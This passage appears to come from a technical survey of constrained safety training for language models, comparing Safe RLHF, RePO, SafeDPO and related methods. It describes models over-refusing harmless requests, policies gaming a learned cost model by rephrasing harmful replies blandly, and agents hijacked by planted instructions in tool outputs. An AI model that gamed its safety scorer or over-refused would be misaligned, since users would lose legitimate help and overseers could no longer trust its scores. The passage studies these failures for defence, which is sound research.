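where w is the more harmful reply, l is the less harmful one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The sign s is +1 for a reply labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term puts the two replies in order. The others push harmful replies above zero and safe ones below it, which gives a cost limit of zero its meaning.

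Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed on 69 per cent of the helpfulness rankings and 67 per cent of the safety rankings, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. On their evaluation prompts, the share of replies that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to beating the original model about 89 and 80 per cent of the time, respectively.

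They also tried seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both qualities, but less than the moving multiplier did. The other weights improved one quality but worsened the other. The weights tested were far apart, so a better fixed weight may lie between them.

These results are from 2023, on a model that is now very old. Later work has mostly kept the separate labels and changed the average limit, the cost model or the reinforcement learning.

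### How harmless answers can offset a harmful one

Dai and colleagues first required C ≤ 0 for every reply, then relaxed this to C ≤ 0 on average because the strict version is hard to train. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) show what the relaxation allows with two example prompts, one asking for a recipe and the other for instructions for a poison.

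| Reply to | Cost | Cost above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe request | −10 | 0 |
| Poison request | +5 | 5 |
| Average | −2.5 | 2.5 |

The average cost is below zero, so the policy meets the limit and λ falls, although one of its two answers is harmful. The poison answer's cost could rise to 10 before the limit took effect. If the model became more cautious about recipes and lowered the recipe answer's cost to −16, the poison answer's cost could reach 16. A robot's safe steps can lower its average cost, but they cannot cancel out the dangerous steps in this way because each safe step has a cost of 0.

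Peng and colleagues found the problem in training too. They started from a model whose average cost was already within the limit, even though nearly half its replies were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make it safer. Their method, RePO, instead penalises the quantity in the last column of the table, and it reduced the number of unsafe replies.

RePO splits each batch by cost. It trains the policy on reward alone for replies with a cost of zero or less, and on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ) for the rest. The multiplier λ rises with the average excess of cost above zero and never falls, so it needs a cap. This is the usual difficulty with a limit of zero, but it is milder here because a large λ does not affect replies that the cost model scores as safe.

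The published formula clips the cost term incorrectly by taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values. This removes the correction once a costly token has become much more likely. A reimplementation should take the larger value, as P3O does.

The table gives the share of replies judged safe, first by the cost model and then by GPT-4. SACPO trains directly on preference pairs, without a cost model.

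| Method | Alpaca-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0%, 23.7% | 41.6%, 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6%, 51.2% | 76.7%, 45.9% |
| SACPO | 80.7%, 59.5% | 53.7%, 25.0% |
| RePO | 96.1%, 72.0% | 91.5%, 68.6% |

RePO ranked first on both measures and slightly raised the helpfulness score, which Safe RLHF lowered. But GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of RePO's replies unsafe. A constraint on every prompt is only as strict as the cost model that checks it, and training still enforces it with a penalty, which does not rule out individual violations.

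### Certified limits and limits on the worst replies

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the average but add a statistical test. They train under a deliberately strict limit, then calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost over prompts they had set aside. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

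Suppose the limit is 0 and the test replies have an average cost of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 5. With 1,000 prompts, the 95 per cent upper bound on the average is −0.3 + 1.65 × 5/√1000 = −0.04, so the model passes. With 500 prompts, the bound is 0.07, so the model fails.

The guarantee covers the cost model's average score on similar prompts, not individual replies or actual harm, and the two-prompt policy could satisfy it. The cost model also trains only on rankings, without the safety labels. Adding 3 to every cost would leave its loss unchanged, so a score of zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and harmful replies.

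Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. They sort each model's replies by cost, compare the original and new models rank by rank, and require an average improvement of at least κ, counting ranks where the new model is worse as zero. Suppose half the original model's replies have a cost of −5 and half a cost of 5, while the new model's have costs of −25 and 15. The better half improves by 20 and the worse half counts as zero, so the average is 10. This satisfies κ = 10, the value used in the experiments, although the worse half of the replies has become much more harmful. The paper's guarantee assumes that such setbacks vanish, which, according to the paper, typically happens near the end of training.

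A version that counts only the highest-cost replies, as CVaR does, closes most of this gap. The cost model scored 97 per cent of its replies as safe, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF and 92 per cent for the version that weights all ranks equally. It was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost.

On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, the benefit was much smaller. An independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6 per cent of prompts and more harmful on 24.9 per cent, with ties on the rest. That difference was smaller than the spread between training runs.

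### Fixed penalties and training without reinforcement learning

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty on the average cost above the limit, λ · max(0, J_C − d), the same form as P3O's. Their theorem bounds this excess by ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where every reward lies between −R_max and R_max. The threshold for λ should be twice as large, 2R_max/ε. With R_max = 1 and λ = 10, for example, the theorem's bound on the excess is 0.1. But a policy with a reward of 1 and an excess of 0.19 scores 1 − 10 × 0.19 = −0.9, which is higher than the score of a safe policy with a reward of −1.

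Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate, despite its name, applies only to the average cost. But their costs lie between 0 and 1, so a harmless reply cannot have a negative cost that cancels out the cost of a harmful one.

Other methods avoid reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to a reference model. SafeDPO (Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds binary safety labels. If the more helpful reply is harmful and the other is safe, SafeDPO treats the safe one as preferred. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives SafeDPO as a special case of a broader family and drops pairs in which both replies are harmful.

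For a safe winner w and a harmful loser l, the SafeDPO loss is

−log σ(u − C), where u = β · log[ (π(w)/π_ref(w)) / (π(l)/π_ref(l)) ]

Here C is a fixed safety penalty and β controls how far the policy may move from the reference model. If u = 2, the loss is 0.13 with C = 0 but 3.05 with C = 5, so the penalty makes training keep widening the gap between the two replies.

This penalty applies to each reply, so a harmless answer elsewhere cannot offset it, but it sets no upper limit on the chance of harm. In the ideal solution, the penalty divides the odds of a harmful reply by exp(C/β). Suppose the reference model gives a harmful reply 99 per cent of the time and the harmless alternative is equally helpful. The trained model still gives the harmful reply 40 per cent of the time when C/β = 5, and 0.4 per cent of the time when C/β = 10.

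Nguyen and colleagues tried penalties from 5 to 50 on a model with half a billion parameters. A penalty of 30 worked best, and at 40 and above the model became less helpful without becoming more harmless. They don't discuss one drawback of dropping pairs, which is that the model learns nothing from a prompt if every sampled reply to it is harmful. Such prompts may be the ones on which it most needs training. Adding a safe reply by hand would fix this.

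*Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies the constraint to each example in supervised fine-tuning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing its weights.

### Refusing harmless requests

A language model can nearly always lower its cost by refusing, much as a robot can by standing still. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit, therefore measures both harmful compliance and refusal of harmless requests. Standard tests for refusal of harmless requests, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, use prompts that sound risky but are harmless, such as "How do I kill a computer process?"

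Pandit and colleagues tested models on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. By human judgement, the Safe RLHF model responded correctly to 221 of the harmless prompts and 179 of the harmful ones. Their own model responded correctly to 225 and 191, so it was safer without refusing more. Both models failed on at least a tenth of the harmless prompts.

Better labels may not be enough to prevent over-refusal, as *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained with correct safety labels still reject harmless queries. Errors in a learned cost make this worse as the policy improves. Suppose 2.45 per cent of replies are harmful, as after the third round of Safe RLHF, and the cost model misjudges 14 per cent of both harmful and harmless replies, roughly its error rate on test data from that round. Out of 1,000 replies, it flags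 21 harmful ones and 137 harmless ones, so about 87 per cent of the penalties discourage acceptable answers. The real error rate on ordinary replies may be lower, but the share of flags that are false alarms rises as harmful replies become rarer.

One remedy is to limit refusals as well. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains models that read text and images with one limit on harmful assistance and another on refusing legitimate requests, each with its own multiplier. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several replies to the same prompt instead of using a critic. An earlier paper, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), found that removing the critic reduced accuracy only slightly, with constrained GRPO getting 88.7 per cent of school mathematics problems right, compared with 89.1 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian.

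The refusal limit failed at first because an off-the-shelf scorer overstated refusals by 0.16. The limit's multiplier rose to between 1.5 and 3.0, although a judge estimated the rate of unnecessary refusals at only 2 per cent. The harm rate on new prompts was 7.6 per cent, only slightly below the 8.9 per cent from ordinary GRPO.

If the refusal limit is 5 per cent and the scorer adds 16 points to every score, a model that never refuses still appears to be 11 points over the limit, so the multiplier can only rise. The error doesn't affect comparisons between replies, because it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. A scorer can therefore rank replies well and still push the multiplier too high, so designers should check its average score against human judgements before using it to enforce a limit.

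### Lower scores without less harm

A policy trained against a cost model can learn to avoid whatever raises the model's score instead of avoiding harm. Pandit and colleagues describe a reply to a question about how a character in a novel could pick a lock. The reply advised calling a locksmith, but the Safe RLHF cost model scored it 0.80 and classed it as unsafe, apparently because of the words about lock-picking. A policy could lower such a score by changing its vocabulary, and a harmful reply in bland language might avoid the penalty.

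They blame the misjudged examples on the rankings in the cost model's loss. They argue that because five replies produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, the comparisons can push a safe reply's score above zero, which marks it as unsafe. The misjudged examples are real, but this explanation is weak. In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison includes the labels of both replies, so ten comparisons give twenty label terms. Five safe replies can also all score below zero and still be ranked correctly.

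The comparison of the two cost models is also puzzling. On 1,000 prompts, the Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 of the Safe RLHF policy's replies as safe. Peng and colleagues measured a safe rate of 90.6 per cent on other prompts. Harder prompts may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that the two groups used different thresholds or versions of the model.

Independent judges give clearer evidence. In the results from Peng and colleagues, Safe RLHF beat SACPO on Alpaca-7B by 10 points according to the cost model, but lost by 8 points when GPT-4 was the judge. One would expect this reversal if Safe RLHF had partly learned to satisfy the cost model. It is not proof, because GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts and the reversal did not occur on the Llama model.

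Improvements also tend to shrink when measured by something other than the training signal. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, Pandit and colleagues counted 106 safe replies from their model and 22 from Safe RLHF, but they used their own cost model to score the replies. When people compared replies to 1,172 prompts, they judged Pandit and colleagues' model less harmful in 58 per cent of cases and more harmful in 39 per cent.

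The main remedy for this problem is to keep retraining the cost model on the policy's new outputs, as Safe RLHF does in each round. Annotators then label the replies that the policy has learned to produce, including those that the previous cost model wrongly scored as safe. The fall in harmful replies to 2.45 per cent is good evidence for the whole procedure, since people judged the replies. It does not isolate the effect of retraining, because red-teaming added new prompts at the same time. The labels also become harder to predict. The cost model classified 95.6 per cent of test replies correctly in the first round, but about 85 per cent in the next two.

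A penalty on moving too far from the original model also helps, because it keeps the policy's output closer to the text the cost model was trained on. Neither measure removes the need for a final test with judges who had no part in training.

### Agents that use tools

Unlike a model that gives a single reply, an agent that uses tools takes many steps, as a robot does, and one of them can do irreversible harm long before the final message. If each call has a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful, a task with 50 calls has a 4.9 per cent chance of including at least one harmful call. The cost therefore has to cover the calls themselves, because the final reply can be polite even if the agent has deleted a database.

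Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, train agents in a sandbox with simulated tools. They classify both user requests and tool outputs as benign, malicious or sensitive, because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file. They report better resistance to malicious requests and planted instructions, with strong performance on ordinary tasks.

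*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) introduces MOSAIC, a method that trains agents to plan, check the plan for safety, and then either act or refuse. The reward comes from a language model that compares whole runs of a task. The benefits varied between models. MOSAIC halved the harmful-task score of Qwen2.5-7B and raised refusal of planted instructions by up to 25 points. It also nearly doubled the completion of harmless tasks by Qwen3-4B-Thinking, so the extra safety did not come from refusing everything.

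Both methods shape the reward rather than set an explicit cost limit, so a designer cannot specify a limit such as one unauthorised deletion in 10,000 tasks. A constrained version could assign a cost to each unauthorised call, train a cost critic on partly finished tasks and include the remaining budget in the agent's context. These results give little evidence about how well that would work.

### What carries over from robots

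The mathematics of multipliers and penalties carries over well to language models because it does not depend on what the policy controls. A multiplier can lag behind a chatbot's costs as it does behind a robot's, and a fixed penalty still needs to exceed an unknown threshold. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, notes that limits on expected cost cannot certify individual actions, and the two-prompt example shows the same for text. Agents also need a filter on dangerous tool calls. A program can reliably block deletions outside one folder, but deciding whether an email is fraudulent requires another learned judge.

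Algorithm rankings and settings such as η = 0.035 from the robot benchmarks should be retested before being applied to language models. The benchmarks use exact costs, while most failures in this section come from errors in a learned cost. Language models also start with broad skills, so an early penalty is less likely to stop them from learning the task at all, but they can easily lower the cost by refusing.

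The biggest difference is that users look for a language model's weaknesses and can try thousands of phrasings until one works, while the hazards on a simulated floor are placed at random. A low harm rate on a fixed set of prompts is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a low collision rate over random layouts, and the final tests should include attackers who can adapt to the trained model.
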